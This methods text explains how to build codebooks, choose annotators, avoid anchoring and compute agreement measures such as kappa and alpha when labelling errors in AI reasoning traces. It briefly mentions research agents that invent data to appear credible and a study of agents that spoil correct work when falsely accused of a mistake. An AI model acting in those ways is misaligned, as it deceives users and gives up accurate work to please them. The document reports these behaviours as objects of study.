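Saunders, Sim and colleagues (2017), in *Saturation in qualitative research*, found that researchers use the term "saturation" inconsistently, and distinguished four approaches to it. The definitions collected in *Determining an Appropriate Sample Size for Qualitative Interviews* include new data hardly changing the codebook, every code having occurred at least once, and two focus groups in a row producing no new themes.

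*A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research* describes another measure, which divides the number of themes found so far by the number in the whole sample. Researchers report when this ratio passed 80% or 90%. They can calculate it only after coding the whole sample, and it doesn't account for themes that never occurred there. Readers therefore need to know the stopping rule and the kind of traces it was applied to.

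A stopping rule can miss rare kinds of error. Suppose annotators stop looking for new categories after 50 errors in a row have added none. If a kind of error makes up a share *p* of all errors, the chance that it is absent from *n* randomly chosen errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A kind with a 5% share therefore has an 8% chance of being absent from those 50, while one with a 1% share has a 61% chance. The rule is good enough for common errors, but a designer has to search deliberately for examples of rare, serious ones.

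Annotators can also see a pattern many times without creating a category for it. Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, had five models attempt 230 programming tasks. Two experienced programmers open-coded the 725 traces from 145 of the tasks, a far larger development sample than Huang and colleagues' 48. They then labelled the remaining 425 traces independently, reaching a kappa of 0.71, and marked any trace they couldn't classify as "Pending". After reviewing the pending traces with an arbitrator, they added a fifteenth action, "Style Check", for passages in which the model checks formatting and coding conventions.

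Style checks were not rare, since one common combination of actions that includes them occurred in 52 of the 1,150 traces. The team had picked the 145 tasks at random, so the first 725 traces must have contained dozens of style checks. The annotators had probably overlooked them or counted them as something else, and noticed them only after they had a label for actions that fit no existing category. When a category is added this late, the annotators should also recheck the traces they have already labelled, or its frequency will come out too low.

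### Having a model propose the categories

Open coding is slow, and language models can now do much of it. In *Reading, Not Thinking*, Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) studied why models often do worse when a question is given as an image of text instead of as ordinary text. GPT-5.2 read 1,000 wrong answers and produced 415 codes. It then compared further errors with this list, and a person approved or rejected every new code, merger or change of description. The team stopped after 50 errors in a row had produced no new code, and it dropped most codes that had occurred only once. A human expert grouped the rest into seven categories and a miscellaneous one. The model's part of the analysis, which included classifying 5,245 errors, cost about $500.

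The person in this procedure reviewed changes to the list. If GPT-5.2 wrongly assigned an unfamiliar error to an existing code, the list didn't change, so there was nothing to review and the category the error needed could remain missing. GPT-5.2 was also one of the seven models under study, so it coded some of its own mistakes.

To test the finished categories, Sun and colleagues took a sample of 50 errors and compared the labels two human experts had agreed on with labels from two models. Kappa was 0.57 for GPT-5.2 and 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.5. The most disputed boundary was between "conceptual" errors, which come from relying on a false belief, and "reasoning" errors, which come from misapplying correct knowledge. To call an error conceptual, an annotator has to name both the false belief and the fact that contradicts it.

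That test is sensible but too broad. If a model multiplies the probabilities of two dependent events as if they were independent, it has misapplied a correct rule, but an annotator can also name a false belief, that the events are independent. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their main claim, that image input leaves knowledge and reasoning intact, depends on this boundary.

Their codebook also tells annotators that conceptual and reasoning errors make up about 90% of all cases. That figure can't be right, because calculation and format errors alone account for 17% of errors with text input and about 25% with image input in the results. Codebooks should leave out such figures even when they are accurate, because annotators who are unsure will lean towards the category they expect to be common, which can raise agreement without making the labels more correct.

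In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2025) used five models from different developers for open coding of long reports by AI systems that search the web. The team expected different models to yield different codes. It wanted to avoid the biases of relying only on intuition or earlier literature, but it gave the models starting concepts from two earlier studies, so the method was partly top-down. Merging similar codes and discarding rare ones left 51 concepts. Three human experts reduced these to 14 categories over three rounds of about five hours' discussion each, and the team grouped the categories under reasoning, retrieval and generation. A check on 36 records from two systems that had not been used to build the categories produced no new category.

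Some of the 14 definitions would still be hard to apply. "Lack of Analytical Depth" and "Deficient Analytical Rigor" both cover analyses that lack rigour. "Strategic Content Fabrication" covers data or methods that an agent invents to create a false impression of credibility. An annotator can find out that a dataset doesn't exist, but can't tell from the text why the agent invented it. The definition would work better if it left out the agent's purpose.

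### What a codebook entry contains

Qualitative researchers have a standard form for codebook entries. The codebook in *The Impact of Cybervictimization on the Self-Management of Chronic Conditions*, a health study based on interviews, follows guidelines by MacQueen. Each entry has a label, a short definition, a full definition, instructions on when to use the code and when not to, and an example. *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* used much the same parts, then tested the entries on some of the answers to see whether neighbouring codes overlapped.

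Overlap is a particular problem with reasoning errors, because one failure often fits two descriptions. In Abdollahi and colleagues' study, Claude had to follow a program that finds a number's largest prime factor. It stopped at 2,639 without checking whether that number was prime (it is not, since 7 × 13 × 29 = 2,639). The team labelled this "lack of fact verification", but Claude also ended a loop too early, which the team counts as a "control flow error". To help annotators agree on such cases, the codebook entry for a reasoning error also needs a borderline example and a rule for telling that error apart from the category they are most likely to confuse it with.

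| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Label | Wrong operation |
| Definition | The step uses an arithmetic operation that does not fit the situation in the problem. |
| What counts | Adding when items leave; multiplying when people share items out; subtracting in the wrong order, as in 4 − 41. |
| What does not count | The right operation with a wrong result, as in 41 − 4 = 36 ("calculation error"). The right operation on a wrong number, as in 41 − 5 = 36 ("wrong quantity"). A later step that only repeats the wrong total ("inherited error"). |
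| Clear case | The shop gives away 4 pens, and the step reads "41 + 4 = 45". |
| Borderline case | "41 + 4 = 46". Both the operation and the sum are wrong. Use "wrong operation", because the step would still be wrong with the sum corrected. |
| Rule against the nearest neighbour, "misread problem" | If the trace puts the misreading into words, as in "the shop receives 4 pens", label that sentence "misread problem" and the addition "inherited error". If only the calculation shows it, use "wrong operation". |

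The two examples that come to 36 show why the exclusions need worked cases. An annotator who looks only at the result can't tell a calculation error from a wrong quantity. The last rule depends only on what the trace contains, because an annotator can't tell from the text what caused the error.

The entry doesn't yet address a case where a model writes "41 + 4 = 37", with the wrong sign but the right number. This is a wrong operation under a literal reading of the definition, but a developer looking for misunderstandings would rather call it a slip of notation. The first annotator to see this should bring it to the team, which then adds its decision to the entry as a second borderline case.

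### Broad or narrow categories

A category is too broad if the errors in it need different fixes. Sun and colleagues' calculation category, for example, covers any error involving numbers, formulas or mathematical reasoning. It would include both the wrong operation in the pens trace and every slip in addition, so a developer reading the totals might try to improve the model's arithmetic when the arithmetic was fine.

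Abdollahi and colleagues kept "computation errors" as a broad category and divided it into six subcategories, including basic arithmetic, miscounted lists (one model counted 100 items as 96) and sums with infinity. Computation errors accounted for nearly half of the failures on valid inputs. The team tested whether a software tool could prevent them, and it corrected 58%. The subcategories make it possible to examine which kinds of mistake the tool left uncorrected.

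Narrow categories give annotators more boundaries to learn and leave fewer examples in each category. Sun and colleagues classified up to 150 errors for each pairing of a model and a dataset. With 15 categories, that would average at most ten errors per category, too few to say much about differences between models. They warn against detailed comparisons even with the eight categories they used.

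One solution is to label with narrow categories and combine them into broader ones for reporting. A team can merge two categories at any time by adding up their counts, but it has to reread the traces to split one. Merging categories that annotators confuse with each other also removes those disagreements.

Halim and colleagues' scheme sorts 15 actions into four phases, and two of the actions are easy to confuse. "Solution Comparison" means weighing alternatives before writing the code, and "Post-Hoc Alternative Exploration" means considering them afterwards. A sentence such as "maybe another library would be better" could be either, so the annotator has to check the earlier trace to see whether the model has written its code yet. The first action belongs to the planning phase and the second to the reflection phase, so two annotators who disagree about the action will also disagree about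 the phase.

Some items won't fit any category, however many there are. A codebook needs one label for errors that the annotator understands but can't place ("other") and another for passages in which the annotator can't tell what went wrong ("unclear"). If "other" fills up with similar cases, the list lacks a category, as Halim and colleagues' pending traces showed. Many "unclear" labels suggest garbled traces, missing background or annotators who don't know the subject well enough. A single miscellaneous category mixes these problems, and Sun and colleagues' version also includes the codes that occurred only once. Annotators can add a short note with little effort whenever they use either label, and these notes can be used in the next round of open coding.

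## Choosing annotators and keeping their judgements independent

Anyone who can do school arithmetic can apply the codebook entry for "wrong operation" to the pens trace, but an annotator needs specific knowledge to spot some other errors. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trace in which a model plans how to reset a Python program's logging system. The second of its ten steps calls `logging.shutdown()`. This sounds sensible, but according to Python's documentation, a program should call this function only when it closes and should not use the logging system afterwards. One automatic evaluator marked all ten steps correct. An annotator who neither knew the function nor looked it up would probably have done the same.

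### When expertise matters

Written rules do not make up for knowledge that annotators lack. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people recruited online to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Participants caught 82% of the wrong digits and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for a valid figure, even though those rules appeared on every screen.

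*Validating a forced-choice method for eliciting quality-of-reasoning judgments* (Marcoci, Webb and colleagues, 2023) compared experts and novices as judges of whole arguments. Teams of volunteers had solved 17 problems, including syllogisms and probability puzzles, and written a justification for each answer. Raters saw two justifications for the same problem and chose the better one. The raters in the first study were 218 novices recruited online. Those in the second were six people with postgraduate training in logic or the psychology of reasoning, all of whom had taught logic.

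The experts picked the justification for the more accurate answer 74.4% of the time and the novices 62.2%. Two experts agreed on 81% of pairs and two novices on 71%. Guessing would give 50% on both measures. Part of the gap in accuracy comes from the choice of problems. The experts judged only nine problems, which the researchers had picked to suit their training. On those nine, the experts scored 76% and the novices 66%.

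On one of the nine, a probability puzzle, the experts did worse than the novices (44% against 52%). The puzzle describes two groups of 100 people each, in which 20% of group A and 60% of group B have a flying licence. The task is to find the probability that a randomly chosen person without a licence belongs to group A. Group A has 80 people without a licence and group B has 40, so the answer is 80/120, or 67%. One team wrote out Bayes' theorem in symbols, applied it to people who do have a licence, and got 25%. Marcoci and colleagues suggest that better and worse reasoning may have been hard to tell apart because only 7% of the answers to this puzzle were correct. Another possible explanation is that formal notation like that team's impresses logicians more than a simple count does.

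These results concern human reasoning, in justifications that averaged 162 words, far shorter than many reasoning traces. Every problem had a correct solution, and a rater who preferred a well-argued wrong answer to a badly argued right one was counted as mistaken. The studies support using experts, but they do not show how large their advantage would be when labelling steps in a model's trace.

Experts who have worked together for a long time may choose the same labels because they know the purpose of the research, whatever the written instructions say, as Artstein and Poesio (2008) warn in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. Another team with the same codebook could not then reproduce those labels. Following the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff, Artstein and Poesio recommend at least three annotators, chosen by criteria that others could apply. For the scientific problems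 in *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test set for models that score reasoning steps, annotators needed a bachelor's degree in the subject and had to pass a competency test.

### From training to final label

Once the annotators are chosen, each of the following measures guards against a different error.

| Measure | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Training items with explained answers, kept out of the measured sample | Annotators learn the codebook on items that count, so their early labels follow different rules from their late ones |
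| A qualifying test on new items | People who misunderstand the task add wrong labels |
| Independent first labels | One annotator's mistake spreads to the others |
| Hidden source | Annotators are more lenient with a model they admire |
| Hidden labels from other people and models | Annotators drift towards a label they have seen |
| Random order, different for each annotator | Tiredness or practice affects one model's traces more than another's |
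| An "unclear" option | Guesses count as judgements |
| Preserved originals | Final labels overwrite the first ones, and nobody can calculate agreement |

A qualifying test has to include some hard cases. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, built their test from items on which nearly everyone in a trial had agreed. Such items screen out people who have not understood the task, but they don't show who can apply a difficult boundary rule. For the pens codebook, the test should include a case like "41 + 4 = 46", which the codebook settles. It should leave out cases the codebook does not settle, because they would select people who happen to share the designer's opinion, and agreement would then be higher than the codebook alone would produce.

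The order in which annotators see traces matters because their attention changes as they work. Beck and colleagues' participants spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. If all of one model's traces come first, annotators read those traces most closely.

The two annotators in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* worked under most of these conditions. They labelled how a model continued 500 traces after the researchers had inserted a false step. Each had a separately shuffled file without the labels from the automatic rule or the judge model, and they did not discuss the work until both had returned their files. They disagreed on 13 items. For 12 of these, the researchers adopted the annotator's label that matched their own system's. The researchers disclose that this could raise the system's measured agreement with people by up to 12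 in 500, or 2.4 percentage points.

A third expert can settle such cases without favouring the system. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studies AI agents that spoil correct work when someone falsely accuses them of a mistake. In its written protocol, two experts label each record without knowing which agent produced it, and quote the message or action that supports each label. A third expert then reads both explanations and the original record, and the team keeps the first labels alongside the final ones. The quotations help the third expert see whether the first two relied on different passages or interpreted the same passage differently.

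Marcoci and colleagues did not let raters call two justifications equally good. They think some raters had to guess, and that a third option would have greatly increased reliability. *LSR-Ben* let annotators skip items beyond their knowledge. A team that allows this should publish the number of skipped items, because leaving out the hard ones makes agreement look better.

Annotators can also disagree with themselves. For *EngTrace* (2025), a set of engineering problems, fifteen experts labelled the steps in models' solutions and later relabelled seven solutions each without seeing their earlier labels. Their two attempts agreed with a kappa of 0.828, compared with 0.781 for step labels from different experts. The two figures come from different samples and versions of kappa, but they suggest that much of the disagreement between experts came from each expert's own inconsistency.

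Artstein (2017) explains in *Inter-annotator Agreement* that once a representative sample has shown that the labelling process is reliable, one annotator can label the remaining items, though how many items to label twice depends on the agreement calculation.

### Independent labels and agreed labels

CodeRQ-Bench, Li and colleagues' collection of reasoning about code, has both kinds of label. Three experts first wrote the rules together. One rule is that the reasoning must not claim the code does something it doesn't. Each expert then separately labelled the reasoning as correct or incorrect in 139 traces that summarised code and 252 that looked for bugs. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for three or more annotators, was 0.91 for the summaries and 0.95 for the bug detection. The experts disagreed on 4.32% of the summary traces and 3.57% of the bug-detection traces, and discussed these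 until they agreed. If a disagreement exposed an unclear rule, they rewrote the rule and relabelled the affected traces.

The percentages correspond to six summaries and nine bug-detection traces. Six split votes among 139 traces, with about 80% of the traces correct, give a kappa of roughly 0.91, so the figure is consistent with labels from before the discussion. Labels from after the discussion would have given a kappa of exactly 1, because the annotators talked until they all agreed.

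That score of 1 would be useless as a measure of reliability. Suppose two annotators label the line "41 + 4 = 37", which the pens codebook does not yet cover. One writes "wrong operation" and the other "slip of notation". After a short discussion, the second gives way and both record "wrong operation". Another pair with the same codebook might end up with "slip of notation", because the first pair's choice depended on who argued better or was more senior. Reliability concerns how new annotators would apply the written rules without having heard that discussion. Artstein and Poesio therefore rule out data for this purpose if annotators discussed their judgements, decided by majority vote, or consulted each other about problems the instructions did not cover.

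Discussion is still a good way to produce final labels because it catches oversights and reveals gaps in the codebook. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report with advice on working with experts, recommends that annotators label independently first, then reconcile selected items rather than all of them. Only the labels made before discussion can be used to estimate reliability, however much agreement rises afterwards.

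The same three experts wrote CodeRQ-Bench's rules and applied them, so its high kappas show that those experts understood the rules in the same way, not that other annotators would. If they later changed a rule, the original kappa applies only to the old version. A stricter test would be to give the finished rules to three experts who had no part in writing them.

### Help from a model

Models can save annotators work without showing them the models' labels. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), several models label a collection of utterances, and experts then label those on which the models disagree. The experts see these utterances in random order and without the models' labels, so the labels can't influence their judgements. Because the selected utterances are unusually difficult, the experts' agreement on them would underestimate their agreement on the whole collection.

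Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava (2026), in *ReasonScaffold*, tested what happens when annotators see a model's reasoning but not its label. Four annotators per task labelled 500 utterances from conversations. One task was to mark the sentiment as positive, negative or neutral, and the other was to decide whether the speaker expressed an opinion. The annotators first worked alone, without knowing they would revise their labels. They then read a model's examples and step-by-step analysis of each utterance. They were to change a label only if the analysis showed something they had missed or clarified an ambiguous boundary.

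| Task | Kappa before | Kappa after | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.74% |
| Opinion | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.05% |

Changing one label can at best turn one disagreement between two annotators into an agreement, so changing 0.74% of all labels can make them agree on at most 1.48% more of the utterances. That can raise kappa by 0.22 only if chance agreement is already above 90%, which means that almost all the utterances had the same sentiment label. In that case, the two annotators initially disagreed on no more than about eight of the 500 utterances, and the rise in kappa depends on those few.

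The experiment also had no group of annotators who reviewed their labels without seeing the model's reasoning, so some of the changes may have been corrections of slips. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava cite the fact that revisions went in both directions as evidence against the model having influenced the annotators. But a model that suggests "positive" for one utterance and "negative" for another would also produce changes in both directions. They acknowledge that they did not measure the model's influence directly, or whether the revised labels were more correct. The tasks were much simpler than judging a chain of reasoning.

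People produced the first labels in *ReasonScaffold*. A model can instead label first and a person correct its labels, which takes less human work. Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, used both approaches to label the function of each sentence in 204 reasoning traces. Two people independently labelled 40 traces (6,658 sentences) and reached a kappa of 0.865 on each sentence's main function. For the other 164 traces, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed labels and one person checked them all. The kappa between the proposed and final labels was 0.91.

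The 0.91 measures how rarely the checker changed a label, so it doesn't show that the second method was more reliable. A checker who accepted everything without reading it would have scored 1. Ding and colleagues therefore call the figure "workflow concordance" and report it separately from the agreement between their two independent annotators.

### Detecting anchoring

People checking a label may accept it only because it was already there. This is a form of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder and colleagues measured anchoring with 410 people recruited online, who assigned themes such as "mistrust" to quotations from community discussions about health. Five people labelled each quotation. Some participants saw no suggestions, and others saw GPT-4's labels in one of three formats.

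A majority of annotators chose 40% of GPT-4's labels when they saw no suggestions, and 81% to 87% when GPT-4's labels were suggested to them. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotations to 19 when the suggestions appeared as text. GPT-4's labels were the same throughout, but their score against the human labels rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but did not work faster. Schroeder and colleagues note that giving several annotators the same suggestions also inflates agreement between them, and leave open whether experts would be less susceptible.

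The effort needed to reject a suggestion also affects annotators' judgements. Beck and colleagues required some participants to enter the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to enter a correction rejected fewer suggestions and missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. People who were sceptical of AI missed fewer errors, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. Annotators who have to explain why they reject a model's label should therefore also have to explain why they accept one.

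To detect anchoring in a reasoning project, a designer could take 200 steps that experts have already labelled without help from a model. For each annotator, the designer would randomly choose whether each step appears with no suggestion, the correct label or a plausible wrong one. For step 3 of the pens trace, the wrong suggestion could be "calculation error". The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

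| Suggestion shown | Chose the correct label | Chose the planted wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 8% |
| Correct | 92% | 3% |
| Wrong | 55% | 38% |

Anchoring on wrong labels is the difference between 38% and 8%, or 30 percentage points. The table also shows that a correct suggestion raises accuracy by 12 points and a wrong one lowers it by 25, so suggestions raise overall accuracy only if the model is right on more than 25/37 of the steps, about 68%. To test a method like *ReasonScaffold*, the designer would show reasoning for the correct or the wrong label instead of the label, and would also let the group without suggestions look at the steps a second time.

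The planted errors have to resemble the model's real ones. If every planted error were as obvious as a wrong digit, the test would show little anchoring even if annotators accepted most subtle mistakes.

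## Calculating agreement between annotators

Suppose annotators A and B independently label the same 200 steps as correct or wrong.

| | B: correct | B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 170 | 8 | 178 |
| A: wrong | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Total | 182 | 18 | 200 |

They chose the same label for 170 + 10 = 180 steps, so their raw agreement is 0.90. Raw agreement can be high even if annotators hardly read the steps, because two people who mark nearly every step correct will agree most of the time.

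### Subtracting chance agreement

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, compares the observed agreement with the agreement the annotators would reach if each labelled at random at their usual rates. Annotator A marks 89% of the steps as correct and annotator B marks 91%. At random, they would both write "correct" for 0.89 × 0.91 = 0.8099 of the steps and both write "wrong" for 0.11 × 0.09 = 0.0099. Chance agreement is the sum, about 0.82.

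kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.90 − 0.8198) / (1 − 0.8198) = 0.0802 / 0.1802 = 0.445

The numerator of kappa is the observed agreement above chance, and the denominator is the maximum possible agreement above chance. Kappa is therefore 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement below chance.

Counting disagreements gives the same result. Random labelling at these rates would produce about 36 disagreements in 200 steps. A and B disagreed on 20, and 1 − 20/36 is about 0.445.

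### The prevalence effect

Now suppose half the steps contain errors. Both annotators mark 90 steps correct, both mark 90 wrong, and they disagree on 20, with each annotator marking ten of those correct. Raw agreement is still 0.90. But each annotator now uses each label half the time, so chance agreement is only 0.50 and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

Both tables contain 20 disagreements. In the balanced table, random labelling would have produced 100, so 20 is a good result. In the lopsided table, it would have produced only 36. Kappa therefore depends on how common each label is, which is called the prevalence effect.

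In *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) describe two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs and judged whether each dog was fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 dogs (88%), but kappa was only 0.18, because only one of those agreements was a rejection. When the researchers changed the data so that the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", and left the seven disagreements alone, kappa rose to 0.77.

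Statisticians have argued for decades over whether this is a flaw. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) cites Kraemer and colleagues, who defend kappa on the grounds that it is hard to measure anything reliably when the things being measured are nearly all alike. If almost every step is correct, annotators have few chances to show that they can recognise a wrong one.

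Calculating agreement separately for each label shows whether that defence applies. A and B used "wrong" 22 + 18 = 40 times between them, and 20 of those labels matched the other annotator's, so agreement on "wrong" is 0.50. They used "correct" 360 times with 340 matches, so agreement on "correct" is 0.94. In the balanced table both figures are 0.90. The low kappa in the lopsided table therefore reflects a real weakness, because when one annotator calls a step wrong, the other agrees only half the time. The vets' figures were 0.94 for "yes" and 0.22 for "no".

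Kappa can also be slightly higher when one annotator is systematically stricter than the other, a difference that a designer would want to find and correct. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* traces this problem and the prevalence effect to work by Feinstein and Cicchetti. Suppose A and B both mark 140 steps correct and 20 wrong, and disagree on 40. If the disagreements divide equally, kappa is 0.375. If A marks all 40 wrong and B marks them correct, kappa rises to 0.41, because annotators who use the labels at different rates would agree less often by chance.

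### Two proposed corrections

The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes chance agreement at 0.50 for two labels, however often the annotators used each label. It therefore equals twice the raw agreement minus 1, which is 2 × 0.90 − 1 = 0.80 for both tables.

Kilem Gwet proposed a different correction, AC1, in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains that AC1 has the same form as kappa but uses a different formula for chance agreement. The formula multiplies each label's average share of use, *p*, by 1 − *p*, adds up the results, and divides by the number of labels minus 1. In the lopsided table, the average shares are 0.90 and 0.10, so chance agreement is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.88.

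A useful test of all these measures is to apply them to two annotators who each mark a random 10% of the steps as wrong without reading them. The last column shows the results they would get on average.

| Measure | Lopsided table | Balanced table | Random labels, 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.445 | 0.80 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
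| Gwet's AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Agreement on "wrong" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

PABAK is meant to remove the effect of prevalence, so a large gap between PABAK and kappa suggests that prevalence or differences in the annotators' labelling habits have affected kappa. But PABAK contains no information beyond raw agreement, and it describes an imaginary sample in which half of the steps are wrong. *Virtual audits of the urban streetscape*, a study of how reliably people record street features from photographs, therefore recommends PABAK only as an addition to kappa.

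Gwet argues for AC1 partly on the grounds that kappa estimates chance agreement from all of the labels, as if annotators had assigned every one at random, when most are considered judgements. AC1 is also steadier than kappa when one label dominates. Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen’s Kappa and Gwet’s AC1*, favoured AC1 after comparing the two on diagnoses of personality disorders in 67 patients, though Gwet was a co-author.

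The last column of the table shows the weakness of AC1, since two people who ignore the steps would score 0.78. For a fixed level of raw agreement, AC1 goes up as errors become rarer, while kappa goes down. An AC1 of 0.88 for a pair who match on only half of their "wrong" labels would badly mislead someone who wants to know whether annotators find the same errors. For labels on reasoning steps, kappa with the agreement on each label is more informative than either correction alone. Publishing the four counts is better still, because readers can then calculate any measure they prefer.

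### More than two annotators, and missing labels

Cohen's kappa works for two annotators. Fleiss' kappa allows more by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. If two of three annotators call a step correct and the third calls it wrong, one of the three pairs agrees, so the agreement on that step is 1/3. In general, if *n* of *J* annotators choose a label, they form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 agreeing pairs out of *J*(*J* − 1)/2. Observed agreement is the average of the per-step agreement over all steps.

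Suppose three annotators label 100 steps. All three write "correct" for 80 steps and "wrong" for 5. Only one writes "wrong" for another 10 steps, and two write it for the remaining 5. Observed agreement is (85 × 1 + 15 × 1/3) / 100 = 0.90. They used "wrong" for 35 of their 300 labels, or 11.7%, so chance agreement is 0.883² + 0.117² = 0.794, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.51.

Fleiss' kappa combines all annotators' labels into a single set of rates, while Cohen's kappa uses separate rates for each annotator. Fleiss designed it for studies where different annotators may label different items. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2024) consider it unsuitable when the same people label every item, though many projects use it that way. Those projects can also publish Cohen's kappa for each pair of annotators, which may reveal that one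 annotator disagrees with all the others.

Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels on every item. Krippendorff's alpha does not, which makes it useful when annotators skip items or share out the work. It is defined through disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

In this small example, a dash means that the annotator did not label the step.

| Step | A | B | C | Share of pairs that disagree |
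|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Correct | Correct | 0 |
| 2 | Correct | Correct | – | 0 |
| 3 | Wrong | – | Wrong | 0 |
| 4 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong | 2/3 |
| 5 | Wrong | – | – | Not used |

Step 5 is excluded because it has only one label, and measuring agreement requires at least two. That leaves ten labels, six "correct" and four "wrong". Observed disagreement is the average of the last column, weighted by the number of labels on each step: (3 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0 + 3 × 2/3) / 10 = 0.20. Expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the ten differ. Of the 45 possible pairs, 6 × 4 = 24 differ, so expected disagreement is 24/45 = 0.533. Alpha is 1 − 0.20/0.533 = 0.625.

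For two annotators with no missing labels, alpha is only approximately equal to Cohen's kappa, although James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, describes them as mathematically equivalent. Alpha, like Fleiss' kappa, calculates chance agreement from the annotators' combined labels, and it adds a small correction for sample size. In the lopsided table the difference is negligible (0.446 against 0.445). In the example where A alone calls 40 steps wrong, alpha is 0.38 and kappa 0.41, so the one-sided disagreement barely raises alpha.

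Alpha can handle missing labels, but it does not correct for annotators who skip the hardest steps.

### Scores on a scale

When annotators score traces as 0, 0.5 or 1, the size of a disagreement matters. Scores of 0.5 and 1 are closer than scores of 0 and 1, but plain kappa counts both pairs as complete disagreements. Weighted kappa gives partial credit when the scores are close.

| | B: 0 | B: 0.5 | B: 1 |
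|---|---|---|---|
| A: 0 | 22 | 7 | 1 |
| A: 0.5 | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| A: 1 | 1 | 7 | 22 |

Two annotators rate 100 traces on a three-level scale. They agree on 70, differ by one level on 28 and differ by two levels on 2. Unweighted kappa is 0.55. Linear weights count a one-level difference half as much as a two-level difference. The observed disagreement is then (28 × 0.5 + 2 × 1) / 100 = 0.16, the disagreement expected by chance is 0.42, and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.16/0.42 = 0.62. Quadratic weights count a one-level difference only a quarter as much as a two-level difference, which raises kappa to 0.70. Because the choice of weights changes kappa for the same labels, a team should choose its weights before seeing the results and report which weights it used.

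On scales with many values, researchers often measure agreement with a correlation, which can be a serious mistake. Klie and colleagues give an example in which one judge scores four items 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another scores them 3, 4, 5 and 5. The Pearson correlation is 0.94 because the scores rise together, even though the judges never give the same score.

Klie and colleagues recommend the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the items. It has several forms, which range from 0.20 to 0.90 in this example. The form that gives 0.90 measures consistency and does not count one judge's more generous scoring as disagreement. The form for absolute agreement between judges drawn from a larger group gives 0.42. Another form estimates the reliability of the judges' average score and gives 0.59. This form is the relevant one if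 a developer will train a model on averages, but it would overstate how far anyone can trust a single judge's score.

Krippendorff's alpha also works for scores, using the squared difference between two scores to measure disagreement. It gives 0.18 for the same two judges. The appropriate measure of disagreement depends on the scale, and ratings made up of several separate scores need their own measure.

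### Several labels on one step

If annotators may tick several error categories for a step, the simplest solution is to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate a kappa for each. Suppose two annotators label 100 faulty steps, and for each category, the number of steps ticked only by the first annotator equals the number ticked only by the second.

| Category | Both tick | Neither ticks | Only one ticks | Kappa |
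|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong operation | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0.78 |
| Calculation error | 40 | 50 | 10 | 0.80 |
| Misread problem | 1 | 95 | 4 | 0.31 |

Moons and Vandervieren combine the categories into one figure by adding up the agreement above chance in every category and dividing by the maximum possible total. That gives 0.76 here, while the simple average of the three kappas is 0.63. An advantage of the pooled figure is that an unused category adds nothing to it, whereas that category's own kappa would be 0/0 and make the average undefined. But rare categories have little influence on the pooled figure, so 0.76 doesn't reflect how poor the agreement is on "misread problem". The separate kappas should always be reported with it.

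The method counts two annotators as agreeing when both leave a box empty. That seems right if they considered every category, but less so if they stopped after ticking the first one that fitted. A category that everyone ticks every time adds nothing to the score, even though the annotators agree on it perfectly.

For codebooks with subcategories, Moons and Vandervieren measure agreement on a subcategory only among the annotators who could have chosen it. If A labels a step "computation error" and B labels it "wrong operation", B never reaches the list of computation errors, so B can't disagree about which kind it is. They also give less weight to subcategories that were seldom available, because otherwise a single disagreement over a subcategory available on only one step could lower the overall agreement figure.

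### Passages with different boundaries

When annotators choose which passages to mark, a common shortcut is to treat each word as an item and calculate kappa on the words. But most words are unmarked, which makes the agreement table extremely lopsided, and the annotators were judging passages rather than single words.

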